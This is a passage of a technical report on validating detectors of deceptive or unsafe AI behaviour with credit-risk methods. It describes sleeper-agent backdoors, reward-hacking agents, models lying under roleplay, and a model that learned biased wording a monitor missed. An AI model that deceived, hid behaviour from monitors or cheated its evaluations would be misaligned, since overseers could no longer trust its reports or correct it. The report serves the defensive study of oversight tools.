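# Validating Detectors of Deceptive or Unsafe AI Behaviour with Methods from Credit Risk Rating Validation

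## What AI detectors and bank rating systems have in common

A detector of deceptive or unsafe AI behaviour is a program that scores what an AI system has done or is about to do, with higher scores for more suspicious cases. Developers use detectors to choose which cases a person should review, to block actions, and sometimes to estimate how often a system misbehaves. Validation tests whether the scores are good enough for those uses. Banks must likewise validate the rating systems that grade their borrowers, and they and their supervisors have been developing methods for this since the early 2000s. In both fields, the event of interest is rare, confirmed cases are few, and a score can rank cases correctly but still predict the wrong rates.

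### What a detector takes in and puts out

Detectors differ mainly in what they take as input. An activation probe uses a language model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text, and reduces them to one score. Anthropic published an early example that detects "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt and then do something harmful, such as writing code with a security hole. The researchers gave the model a question about whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They recorded the activations at the last word fragment of each text and subtracted one set from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

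A transcript monitor is usually a second language model that reads the record of what an AI agent did (its messages, tool calls and sometimes its written reasoning) and returns a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100. A trained classifier can take either text or activations as input. Its developers fit it to examples that people have labelled good or bad, and it typically returns a number between 0 and 1. Unlike a probe's score, that number looks like a probability, but cases scored 0.03 will not necessarily turn out to be bad 3% of the time.

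Each score applies to one unit, and alarms are counted per unit. A unit may be a single message, a whole task, or a trajectory (the full sequence of steps an agent takes in one run). A positive case is a unit in which the misbehaviour occurred, and the base rate is the share of positive cases among all units where the detector is in use.

In an invented example that combines these elements, a detector scores whole trajectories. Its developers test it on 20 misbehaving and 400 honest trajectories and set the alarm threshold at the highest score of any honest one. Twelve of the 20 misbehaving trajectories score above the threshold. The developers then deploy the detector on 100,000 trajectories a month and assume that 100 of them misbehave. The base rate of misbehaviour would therefore be 0.1% in deployment, compared with 4.8% in the test set. All later figures about this detector are also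 invented.

### What a rating system does, and why supervisors test it

A bank rating system sorts borrowers by how likely they are to default, or fail to pay. The Deutsche Bundesbank's *Approaches to the validation of internal rating systems* (2003) describes two basic designs. In one, a statistical model calculates a score from risk factors such as a firm's equity capital and sector. In the other, credit experts assign the rating by a standard procedure. Most banks combine the two so that experts can correct the model's result using information it leaves out.

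The bank then groups scores into bands called grades and treats each grade as one class of risk. Each grade has a probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower in it defaults within a set period. The international rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a standard-setting body of central banks and supervisors. Under its internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank needs at least seven grades for borrowers who have not defaulted and one for those who have, and it estimates PDs over one year. Committee guidance distinguishes the PD, which is a forecast, from the default rate, which is measured afterwards and defined as the number of defaults in a group divided by the number of borrowers in it.

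Supervisors care about these forecasts because capital requirements depend on them. Capital is the bank's own money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the public have to. Tasche (2006), in *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, notes that the first Basel standard set a flat 8% requirement for loans to companies, regardless of their creditworthiness. The second standard, Basel II, published in 2004, let approved banks use their own PDs in the calculation. A bank could now lower its capital requirement by predicting fewer defaults. The Deutsche Bundesbank warns that a bank that systematically underestimates its PDs holds too little capital for its risk. Banks using internal ratings were therefore required to validate them regularly, under a supervisor's oversight.

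A detector's predicted rates affect how many reviewers a team hires, whether it lets an agent run unattended, and what it tells others about the safety of its system, but they don't enter any such formula. The temptation to underestimate is similar, though, because the organisation that produces the estimate often gains from a low number.

### Thresholds, curves and areas

Once a detector has a threshold, a few rates describe its performance. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive cases that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative cases that do. In the invented test set, the TPR is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the FPR is 0 out of 400. Precision is the share of alarms that are positive cases. Here it is 12 out of 12, which overstates the detector's performance because precision falls as positive cases become rarer.

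Credit analysts call the TPR the "hit rate" and the FPR the "false alarm rate". They also usually give safer borrowers higher scores, so the score direction in their formulas has to be reversed for a detector. Below, a high score always means suspicious.

Lowering the threshold catches more misbehaviour but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, the AUROC, summarises it in one number. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

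*Measuring the Discriminative Power of Rating Systems* (Engelmann, Hayden and Tasche, 2003) explains the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) with a guessing game. One defaulter and one non-defaulter are drawn at random, and a player guesses that the one with the riskier score is the defaulter, or tosses a coin if the scores are equal. The AUROC is the probability that the guess is right.

The invented detector has an AUROC of 0.95 because it correctly orders 7,600 of the 20 × 400 = 8,000 pairs of one misbehaving and one honest trajectory in its test set. The twelve trajectories above the threshold score higher than all 400 honest ones, which accounts for 4,800 of the correctly ordered pairs. The other eight misbehaving trajectories account for the remaining 2,800, so each scores higher than 350 honest trajectories on average. The detector misses these eight at its chosen threshold, but their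 correctly ordered pairs still count towards its AUROC.

Banks more often draw a cumulative accuracy profile (CAP). The vertical axis is again the TPR, but the horizontal axis is the share of all units, positive and negative, that raise an alarm. In the Bundesbank's example, the 30% of borrowers with the worst scores include 70% of all defaulters, so the curve passes through (0.3, 0.7). A random system's curve follows the diagonal. The accuracy ratio (AR) is the area between the system's curve and the diagonal, divided by the same area for a perfect system.

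AR and AUROC are the same measure on two scales: AR = 2 × AUROC − 1. Engelmann and colleagues give a short proof. We write π for the base rate.

1. At any threshold, the share of all units that raise an alarm is π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.
2. The area under the CAP therefore splits into two parts. The positive cases contribute π × ½, because the area under the TPR plotted against itself is one half. The negative cases contribute (1 − π) × AUROC.
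3. Subtracting the ½ that lies under the diagonal leaves (1 − π) × (AUROC − ½).
4. For a perfect system the AUROC is 1, and the same expression becomes (1 − π) × ½.
5. Dividing the result of step 3 by that of step 4 cancels the factor (1 − π) and leaves 2 × AUROC − 1.

The invented detector's AR is thus 0.90. The two areas are 0.429 and 0.476 at the test set's base rate of 4.8%, and 0.450 and 0.500 at the deployment rate of 0.1%. Their ratio is 0.90 at both rates, provided that the score distribution for misbehaving trajectories and the one for honest trajectories don't change.

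This property is convenient, since a test set can contain far more misbehaviour than the real world does without distorting either number. The picture is less forgiving. As the Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005) warn, the shape of a CAP does change with the share of defaulters, so comparing two such curves by eye across different portfolios can mislead. (The studies give the views of their authors and are not official guidance.)

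AUROC does not depend on the base rate, but it does depend on the population, so a high value can reflect either a good detector or an easy test. The same studies report that accuracy ratios tend to fall between 50% and 80% in practice, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.90, and seem to depend strongly on the make-up of the portfolio. AI detectors can score far higher. Anthropic's two-sentence probe reached an AUROC of 0.993. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions in place of the one they had derived, most did poorly, but the best still reached 0.953. The trigger had changed the activations so strongly that a randomly chosen direction could detect it. The researchers suggested that this effect might come from the way they had planted the backdoor, and left open whether deception that arose naturally would show up as clearly.

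### Ranking well and predicting well

Basel's supervisors wrote that validation is fundamentally about the "predictive ability" of a bank's risk estimates. Tasche notes that this is not a standard statistical term and reports an industry consensus that it means discrimination and calibration. Discrimination, measured by AUROC and AR, is how well the scores separate positive from negative cases. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the rates that occur. Banks usually check calibration by backtesting, which compares each grade's PD with the default rate later observed. The Bundesbank adds a third criterion, stability, which means that the system still works on data that weren't used to build it.

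Two hypothetical detectors show how a detector can be good at discrimination but bad at calibration, or the reverse. Each scores the 100,000 monthly trajectories, of which 100 contain misbehaviour.

The first detector gives every trajectory a probability of 0.1%. These probabilities add up to 100 misbehaving trajectories, which is the number that occurs, so the detector is perfectly calibrated. But it can't rank the trajectories, because they all have the same score. Its AUROC is 0.5, its AR is 0, and any threshold flags either everything or nothing. A reviewer with time for 200 trajectories would do no better using its scores than choosing at random.

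The second detector gives each of the 100 misbehaving trajectories a probability of 100% and each of the 99,900 honest ones a probability of 0.9%. Its AUROC is 1 because every misbehaving trajectory outscores every honest one. But its probabilities add up to about 1,000 misbehaving trajectories, ten times the actual number. The detector would therefore work very well for choosing cases to review but would badly overstate how often the system misbehaves. An ROC curve would not reveal this error, because the curve and its AUROC depend only on the order of the scores.

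Tasche even treats the check on ranking as secondary, because if every grade has its true PD, the grades are automatically in the right order. That is correct, but it assumes that the grades differ in risk. The first toy detector has only one grade, so there is nothing to rank. Banks have a reason not to build such a system. According to the Basel Committee studies, weak discrimination tends to raise a bank's total capital requirement because of the curvature of the capital formula. Detector developers face no such built-in penalty, but they habitually report AUROC, which can detect the failure of the first toy detector but not the second.

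### How far the comparison has gone in print

AI researchers and bank statisticians share some tools because both borrowed them from other fields. The ROC curve came from signal detection theory and, as Engelmann and colleagues note, was used for years in psychology and medicine before credit analysts adopted it. Anthropic evaluated its probes using ROC curves, AUROC and histograms of the scores. It assessed only how well the scores ranked cases, and did not assign a probability of misbehaviour to a given score.

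From the finance side, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, carry over the quantities themselves. Both authors work in the US Federal Reserve System, and their monograph is preliminary, with illustrative numbers throughout. A bank computes its expected loss on a loan by multiplying three things: the PD, the share of the money it will fail to recover, and the amount outstanding at default. For an AI agent, Nagaraj and Lee multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", the range of accounts, records or systems that the action can reach. The first factor plays the part of the PD. They write it as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of a harmful action at any one step and T is the number of steps. With an invented h of 0.1%, a run of 50 steps gives a probability of 4.9%, and a run of 100 steps gives 9.5%. (Nagaraj and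 Lee describe this growth as faster than proportional. The formula makes it slightly slower.)

They use estimates of h from evaluations and adversarial testing to calculate what containment an agent needs, but they do not say how to measure h. A detector is one possible source of these estimates, so it has to be validated before its estimates are used.

Nagaraj and Lee also raise an objection that applies to any borrowing from credit risk. They argue that default rates in a rating grade are fairly stable, while harmful actions by AI agents are rare, attackers adapt to defeat whatever control is in place, and a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently during the test. They conclude that credit-risk formulas are the wrong way to add up harm from agents, and prefer the methods banks use for rare, severe operational failures. For a detector, this objection matters most for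 calibration, because a predicted rate is reliable only for populations similar to the one it was estimated from. Discrimination can hold up when the frequency of misbehaviour changes, but may not if the misbehaviour takes a different form.

Any application of a bank method to a detector below without a cited source is this report's own. The following table of counterparts is also this report's own, except for the points credited to Nagaraj and Lee.

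| In a bank | For a detector | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower | Unit: a message, trajectory or task | A borrower exists before anyone rates it. Someone has to decide where a trajectory starts and stops, and the number of positive cases changes with that decision. |
| Default | Misbehaviour | Missed payments show up in the bank's books. Successful deception may leave no visible trace, and reviewers can disagree about what they see. |
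| PD over one year | Probability of misbehaviour in one unit | Units have no common length. In Nagaraj and Lee's formula the probability rises with the number of steps. |
| Grade | Score band | A bank has seven or more grades, each with a PD. A detector often has one threshold, so two bands, and no rate attached to either. |
| Portfolio | Deployment population | A new model version, a new tool or a new group of users can change the population overnight. |
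| Recession that hits many borrowers at once | Fault in a model that many agents share | Nagaraj and Lee expect agents built on one model to fail together, so adding more agents does not spread the risk. |
| Capital | None | Nagaraj and Lee argue that no reserve can make good an irreversible harm, such as a leak of private data. |

The match between default and misbehaviour matters most, because every rate defined above depends on knowing which cases are positive. A bank that waits a year learns what happened to nearly every loan on its books, whatever grade it gave the borrower. A developer usually learns the truth only about the trajectories that somebody reviews, and reviewers mostly look at the ones that raised an alarm. Banks have a smaller version of this problem, because they never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done. Suppose the invented detector still catches 60%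 of misbehaviour after deployment. Reviewers who open only the alarms will find 60 misbehaving trajectories a month and never see the other 40. They will estimate the base rate at 0.06% instead of 0.1% and will have no record of the detector missing any misbehaviour.

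## Defining the event, the unit and the labels

A bank defines default before it calculates a default rate. Under the Basel Committee's rules, a borrower is in default once it is more than 90 days late on a material debt to the bank, or once the bank considers it unlikely to pay in full unless the bank takes a step such as selling the collateral. The second test requires judgement, so the Committee lists signs that a borrower is unlikely to pay, such as the bank selling the debt at a material loss or filing for the borrower's bankruptcy. *Article 178 Default of an obligor*, part of the Capital Requirements Regulation, makes both tests law.

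The bank must then use the same definition to record defaults and to estimate PDs, and it measures default rates over one year. If it predicted defaults at 90 days late but counted them at 180, its PDs would look too high, because some borrowers catch up in between. The bank also needs a written policy that limits how often it may "re-age" a loan, which means extending the loan and restarting the count of days late. Without this policy, it could lower its default rate just by re-ageing loans.

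Detector developers have similar freedom in defining misbehaviour. Suppose an agent reports that its tests passed when it never ran them. It may have lied, lost track of its work or misread a tool's output. A developer who sees the scores before deciding which of these count as misbehaviour can raise the AUROC without improving the detector. Developers also need to set the time horizon in advance. If an agent plants a flaw that does damage a week later, a label assigned at the end of the trajectory may miss it.

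Some benchmarks now set out such definitions in detail. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, counts a trajectory as deceptive if the agent tells the user something materially misleading about the task, the agent's actions or their results. The labeller checks this against the record of what the agent did, without judging intent. The definition explicitly excludes cases such as honest uncertainty, open refusal, and reliance on a corrupted tool result that the agent had no reason to suspect. *DecepEval* (2026) likewise labels agents on whether they claimed to have information that their tools never returned, and does not count a tool failure alone as deception.

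### Why strategic deception is hard to label

Many detectors, especially activation probes, are meant to detect intent, which execution logs don't record. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has the labelled examples needed to validate such a detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They set aside faults such as flattery, which developers can measure from behaviour and train away. A strategic deceiver, however, might behave well whenever it was being measured.

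Labelling a case as strategic deception requires attributing beliefs and goals to the model. Smith and colleagues treat a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does. This works fairly well for animals because their basic drives are known, so an observer can infer their beliefs from their actions. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. Nearly all a chatbot does is make statements, so there may also be no separate action to compare them with.

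It can be hard to tell whether a model is deceiving strategically or following a learned habit. In an experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, and a second copy of the model decided each case from the summary. The training data rewarded bias towards certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to conceal the bias, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could settle it. They recommend changing the information the model is given about its situation and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. For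 instance, if the model named nationalities openly once told that no monitor was reading, concealment would become the better explanation. The same doubt applies to the sleeper agents that Anthropic's probe detected, since a model can respond to a trigger without trying to mislead anyone.

Roleplay creates another ambiguity, because an author who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader. MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. There may have been a breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, which MASK would label dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. But the reply also described the agent's rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novel might. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably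 written various prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher for those from MASK, but seldom for prompts from real applications. They caution that a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic until someone asks.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then said it was Qwen, which a labeller who knew its usual answer would mark as a lie. The researchers then told it that it could stop roleplaying. This follow-up almost always ended a MASK persona, but Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen unless they gave it strong contrary evidence or used prompts resembling jailbreaks. When the system prompt instead said "Pretend you are" Qwen, the follow-up worked. They conclude that the prompt without "Pretend" had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its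 answer was honest.

These ambiguities affect detectors in practice. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that probes for truth, deception and lying often fail when a model plays a persona with false beliefs. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues warn in *Position* (2026) that deception probes may respond to villainous characters or high-stakes vocabulary instead of deception.

### Ways around the problem

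Smith and colleagues examine five workarounds and find all of them useful but incomplete. One is to take labels from the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. If the reasoning states a plan to deceive, the label is usually clear. But any deception that the model doesn't write down is labelled honest, so the test can't show whether a detector picks up deception itself or only written mentions of it. More capable models may also learn to keep such plans out of their written reasoning.

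Another approach is to train a model, known as a model organism, to hold a known belief and lie about it. But training may change what the model says without changing what it believes, and checking the belief brings back the original problem. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained their own, including models that assume the user is a woman, or a man, but deny knowing the user's gender. They tested the belief indirectly with tasks such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. An earlier model organism, trained to assume a female user, assumed a male one 23% of the time. Their own models made the intended assumption in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with a newer one.

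Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of check is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so the test set can contain only lies that some method can catch. They kept examples in which the belief was visible in the written reasoning. On these models, a monitor that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) of 0.82, while the other detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The researchers attribute part of that lead to how they chose the examples.

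Researchers can instead study deception "in the wild", in agents working on realistic tasks. An agent's actions can contradict its words, which gives firmer evidence of deception than a chat does. But researchers must also rule out a larger number of innocent explanations, and Smith and colleagues think it quite possible that current models don't deceive strategically in such settings at all. Natural cases of any misbehaviour can be scarce. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) collected examples of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by cheating. In preliminary experiments, its agents rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it. Its benchmark, HackBench, has 41 trajectories with natural cheating and 128 into which the researchers inserted it.

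A developer may also hope that a detector trained on simple deception will generalise to strategic deception. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can test this without examples of strategic deception, though they don't claim that the detector will fail. They argue that a company would want test results before pausing a deployment because of an alarm.

Their argument is strong against any claim to have validated a detector of deceptive intent. It is much weaker against a detector of misreporting that can be verified from the execution log, and they regard specific, observable behaviours as a more tractable target. Developers therefore have to choose which misbehaviour to detect. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that their best general-purpose probe raised the average AUROC across ten deception datasets by 0.032 over a baseline, while picking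 the best probe for each dataset after the fact raised it by 0.108. They advise organisations to define the threat first and choose a probe to match.

### Labelling lies instead of deception

The remaining workaround is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever their purpose. Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, takes this approach and defines such statements as lies. Its examples come from six scenarios, which differ in what the lie is about and why the model tells it. Researchers prompted the models to lie in some scenarios and trained them to lie in others.

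The main advantage is that the labeller no longer has to establish a motive. Lies are also easier to produce than strategic deception, so a dataset can include more examples and a wider range of them. In one Liars' Bench setting, a model answers multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics. If it answers correctly under several harmless phrasings but incorrectly when the prompt suggests that the answer would help someone do harm, the benchmark labels the wrong answer a lie.

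That label is reliable only if the answer key is correct, because when the key is wrong, a supposed lie may be a correct answer. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the key for all the samples from one subject model, Llama 3.3 70B. The checker disagreed with the key's answer in 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lying. The checker can make mistakes too, and Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much errors in the key affect published results.

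Roleplay and altered beliefs also make it as hard to tell what a model knows as what it intends. An agent can deceive without making a false statement, by leaving something out, so a detector of known falsehoods may miss some strategic deception, although Smith and colleagues suggest that such a detector would catch strategic deception too. *AgentDecept* has separate categories for concealment and equivocation, and a detector validated only on lies has not been shown to find either. Lying is still the better target for most present detectors, because outsiders can audit at least part of the label, as Cooney and colleagues did. Developers who choose this target should claim only to detect lies.

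Some cases will be doubtful whatever the target. *Telling FIBS* (2026) applies one definition of falsehood to all its data and lets its judges answer "truthful", "untruthful", "ambiguous" or "unverifiable". *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tells its labelling model to return "none" whenever the evidence doesn't clearly point to deception, and counts every "none" as a negative, although under its rubric "none" means only insufficient evidence. A developer who reuses these negatives as examples of honesty will include an unknown number of deceptive cases.

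### Choosing the unit

Banks also have to choose whether to count borrowers or loans. The Basel rules normally apply the definition of default to the whole borrower, but for retail lending a bank may apply it to each loan. A customer who stops paying one of five loans therefore counts as either one default out of one or one default out of five.

This choice matters more for a detector, because one run of an agent can contain hundreds of steps. Every trajectory in HackBench is a positive case, but the median trajectory has 264 commands and the median number labelled as cheating is one. The size of a dataset also depends on the unit. *RH-Detect* (2026), another reward-hacking benchmark, has 4,151 stored rows but 5,174 units, because some rows hold both a cheating and a clean response.

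Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, recommends choosing the unit on which an alarm uses up the review budget. If an alarm sends a whole trajectory to a reviewer, the unit is the trajectory, even if the detector scores every step. Suppose that the detector flags a trajectory when any step scores above the threshold, and that each of n steps in an honest trajectory has a probability p of a false alarm. If the steps are independent, the probability of no alarm is (1 − p)^n, so the FPR of the trajectory is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which has the same form as Nagaraj and Lee's formula for harmful actions. With p at 5%, it is 1 − 0.95^n:

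| Chances to alarm | FPR of the unit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

Steps in the same trajectory are rarely independent, since a topic that causes one false alarm may well cause another. Even without independence, Gao shows that the FPR of the unit is at least p and at most n × p, or 100% if that is smaller. It equals p if the false alarms always occur together in the same trajectories, and n × p if no trajectory ever has more than one. With ten steps at 5% each, the range is 5% to 50%. If the invented detector worked this way, between 4,995 and 49,950 of its 99,900 honest trajectories would raise an alarm each month, so a team that knew only the FPR per step couldn't tell how many reviewers to hire.

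The upper bound is still useful for planning. To keep the FPR of a ten-step trajectory at 1% or less, a developer can keep the FPR of each step at 0.1% or less, regardless of how the steps depend on each other. But longer trajectories give the detector more chances to raise a false alarm, so it is safer to measure the FPR on whole trajectories of the same length as those in deployment.

A mismatch of units can also distort a published result. Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce a deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who had reported a TPR of at least 96% at an FPR of 1%. The probe averages its scores over each response, but the released code set the threshold using the scores of single tokens (word fragments) pooled across responses. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold using response averages instead, the TPR on one roleplaying dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

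### How wrong labels distort the results

Even with a clear definition and unit, some labels will be wrong. In one MASK case that Smith and colleagues examined, a church's AI assistant had information that the building had rodents. Asked whether the staff knew of any, it said yes, but invented the reassuring detail that the rodents were confined to areas away from the sanctuary. MASK's procedure marked the reply as honest because it checked only whether the model had denied that the staff knew.

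Let a be the share of cases labelled positive that are really negative, and b the share of cases labelled negative that are really positive. Each labelled class is then a mixture of the two true classes, which is how *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) models such errors. If the errors have nothing to do with the scores within each true class, it follows that:

- measured TPR = (1 − a) × TPR + a × FPR
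- measured FPR = (1 − b) × FPR + b × TPR

The AUROC compares one labelled positive with one labelled negative. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) splits these pairs by which labels are wrong:

1. Both labels are right with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and the pair is in the correct order with probability AUROC.
2. Both labels are wrong with probability ab, and the pair appears to be in the correct order with probability 1 − AUROC.
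3. Otherwise one label is wrong. Both cases then belong to the same true class, so their order is a coin toss.

Adding these up gives a measured AUROC of ½ + (1 − a − b) × (AUROC − ½), so the accuracy ratio is multiplied by 1 − a − b. That factor is the same for every detector tested on the same labels, so the better of two detectors still scores higher. This agrees with *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015), which shows that one can optimise the AUROC without knowing the error rates. The measured values can still be badly wrong, as the table shows for the invented detector, assuming a true AUROC of 0.95, a true TPR of 60% and a true FPR of zero.

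| Cases and labelling errors (invented) | AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, no errors | 0.950 | 60% | 0% |
| Test set, 2 of the 20 labelled misbehaving are honest | 0.905 | 54% | 0% |
| Test set, 2 of the 400 labelled honest are misbehaving | 0.948 | 60% | 0.3% |
| A month's traffic, 0.5% of honest trajectories labelled misbehaving | 0.575 | 10% | 0% |

The last row shows why labelling errors matter more when positives are rare. A labeller who correctly identifies 99.5% of honest trajectories would mislabel about two of the 400 honest trajectories in the test set, but about 500 in a month's traffic, where only 100 trajectories really misbehave. Five in six labelled positives would then be honest, and a good detector would look almost useless when measured against these labels.

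Errors in the other direction, where misbehaving trajectories are labelled honest, barely change the AUROC but distort the FPR and TPR, which matter for alarms. A measured FPR of 0.3% implies 300 false alarms a month, but there would be none if the true rate were zero. The distortion is worse if the developer sets the threshold at the highest honest score, as in the invented example, because one mislabelled trajectory can then determine the threshold. Suppose one such trajectory is among the 400 labelled honest, and only six of the 20 labelled misbehaving score above it. The measured TPR falls from 60% to 30%, while the AUROC falls only from 0.950 to 0.948.

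These formulas assume random errors, which can only lower the AUROC of a useful detector. But wrong labels can raise it if the labeller and the detector rely on the same misleading cue. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a meta-analysis of research on lying by humans, found that only 36 reports, or 12.46%, had clear, fully verifiable labels. Unverifiable labels may have inflated accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. High agreement between labellers does not guarantee sound labels either. Gupta and colleagues audited DeceptionBench, whose creators claimed 97.1% human agreement, and found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to judge the answer.

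### What to write down before testing

Gao proposes a written contract with eight fields that determine what a detector's result means. Three of them (the baseline for comparison, the calibration rule and the costs) concern how to set and judge a threshold. The other five should be filled in before anyone looks at a score. The entries below are for the invented detector.

| Item | What to fix | Example entry |
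|---|---|---|
| Target | The event, the negative cases and the horizon | By the end of the run, the agent has told the user something about its work that the log contradicts. Tool failures and admitted gaps don't count. |
| Information available | What the detector and the labeller may each read | The detector reads messages and tool calls. The labeller also reads the full execution log. |
| Time of reading | When the detector produces its score | After the final message, so an alarm can start a review but can't block an action. |
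| Unit | The thing on which one alarm counts | One trajectory, with at most one alarm. |
| Related cases | Which cases must stay together | All runs and edited versions of a task go into calibration or into test, never both. |

Whether a test is meaningful can depend on what information the detector receives. Cooney and colleagues removed the system prompt from the transcripts that their monitor read, because the prompt could contain the instruction to lie. When the detector takes its reading determines whether its output is a forecast, like a PD, or a judgement about something that has already happened. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) tests probes that predict deception before the agent decides, and reports how well a probe trained on one stage of a run works at another. A result for one reading time shouldn't be treated as a result for another.

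The rule on related cases is easy to break by accident. *DecepEval* consists of 1,532 pairs, each with a neutral version of a task and a version designed to induce deception. A random split would put the two versions of many tasks on opposite sides, and the test would partly measure whether the detector recognises a task it has already seen. One of the four settings in Gao's audit used a published dataset for predicting refusals, and 207 of the 969 test requests in that setting also appeared in the official training set. Of these, 52 were in the portion that Gao set aside to calibrate the threshold.

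## Measuring discrimination when positive cases are few

Even with sound labels, an AUROC depends on which positive cases are in the test set. The invented detector scored 0.95 on 20 misbehaving trajectories, and another 20 of the same kind would have given a different number. Banks have the same problem when few borrowers in a portfolio default. The usual response is to report a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true AUROC in a stated share of repeated samples, normally 95%. An interval's coverage is the share it achieves in practice. With only 20 positives, some common intervals have coverage much lower than 95%.

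### From pairs of cases to an interval

With m positive and n negative cases, the measured AUROC is an average over all m × n pairs of one positive and one negative case. A pair counts 1 if the detector ranks the two cases correctly, ½ if they tie and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this average the Mann–Whitney statistic, which dates from 1947 and tests whether one group tends to have higher values than another. Engelmann and colleagues note that the average of the measured AUROC over repeated samples is the true AUROC.

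The 8,000 comparisons in the invented test set are not independent. Each misbehaving trajectory is in 400 of them, so one unusually low score can make hundreds of comparisons come out wrong. The variance of the AUROC has to account for this overlap. In what follows, A is the true AUROC, and we assume for simplicity that there are no ties.

1. The variance of an average is the sum of the covariances between all its terms, divided by the square of the number of terms. Here the terms are the m × n comparisons.
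2. Two comparisons with no case in common are independent, so their covariance is zero.
3. A comparison paired with itself contributes its own variance, A(1 − A). There are m × n of these.
4. Two comparisons can share a negative case but have different positive ones. Their covariance is Q₁ − A², where Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore one random negative. There are m × n × (m − 1) of these.
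5. Two comparisons can also share a positive case. Their covariance is Q₂ − A², where Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. There are m × n × (n − 1) of these.
6. Adding everything up and dividing by (m × n)² gives the variance: [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n).
7. A developer doesn't know A, Q₁ or Q₂, and so replaces them with the shares observed in the test set, written Â, Q̂₁ and Q̂₂. But Â² is too large on average, by exactly the variance that the developer wants to estimate. Dividing by (m − 1)(n − 1) instead of m × n corrects for this.

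The result is the estimate that Engelmann and colleagues recommend, here without their allowance for ties:

σ̂² = [Â + (m − 1)Q̂₁ + (n − 1)Q̂₂ − (m + n − 1)Â²] / [(m − 1)(n − 1)]

The standard error of Â, written σ̂, is the square root of its estimated variance. In large samples the error in Â is roughly normally distributed, so the 95% interval is Â ± 1.96σ̂. Since AR = 2 × AUROC − 1, the accuracy ratio has twice the standard error, and its 95% interval is (2Â − 1) ± 1.96 × 2σ̂.

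A simpler formula is enough to test whether a detector can tell the two classes apart at all. If it can't, the two score distributions are the same, and the variance of the AUROC without ties is (m + n + 1)/(12 × m × n). For 20 positives and 400 negatives, the standard error is then 0.066, and any AUROC above about 0.63 would be significantly better than chance. The invented detector's AUROC is well above that, so 20 positives are enough to show that it works to some extent, though they are much less informative about how well it works.

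A score with an AUROC near 0.5 can also contain useful information. Engelmann and colleagues describe a score for which defaulters lie at both ends of the scale and healthy firms in the middle. A detector could behave like this if one kind of deception raised its score and another lowered it. They re-sort the score bands by likelihood ratio, which is the share of all defaulters that fall in a band divided by the share of all non-defaulters that do. In a database with about 3,000 defaults, this raised the AUROC of one accounting ratio from 58.6% to 61.3%. A developer with 20 positives spread over 20 bands would mostly be sorting noise, yet the AUROC on the same data could only go up.

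### What the standard error depends on

A developer who is still planning a test has no scores from which to estimate Q₁ and Q₂. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, addressed this problem for radiologists. They used approximations that follow from assuming exponential score distributions: Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For the invented detector:

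- Q₁ = 0.95/1.05 = 0.90476, and Q₂ = 1.805/1.95 = 0.92564. A² is 0.9025.
- The three terms in the numerator of the variance are 0.0475, 19 × 0.00226 = 0.043 and 399 × 0.02314 = 9.233.
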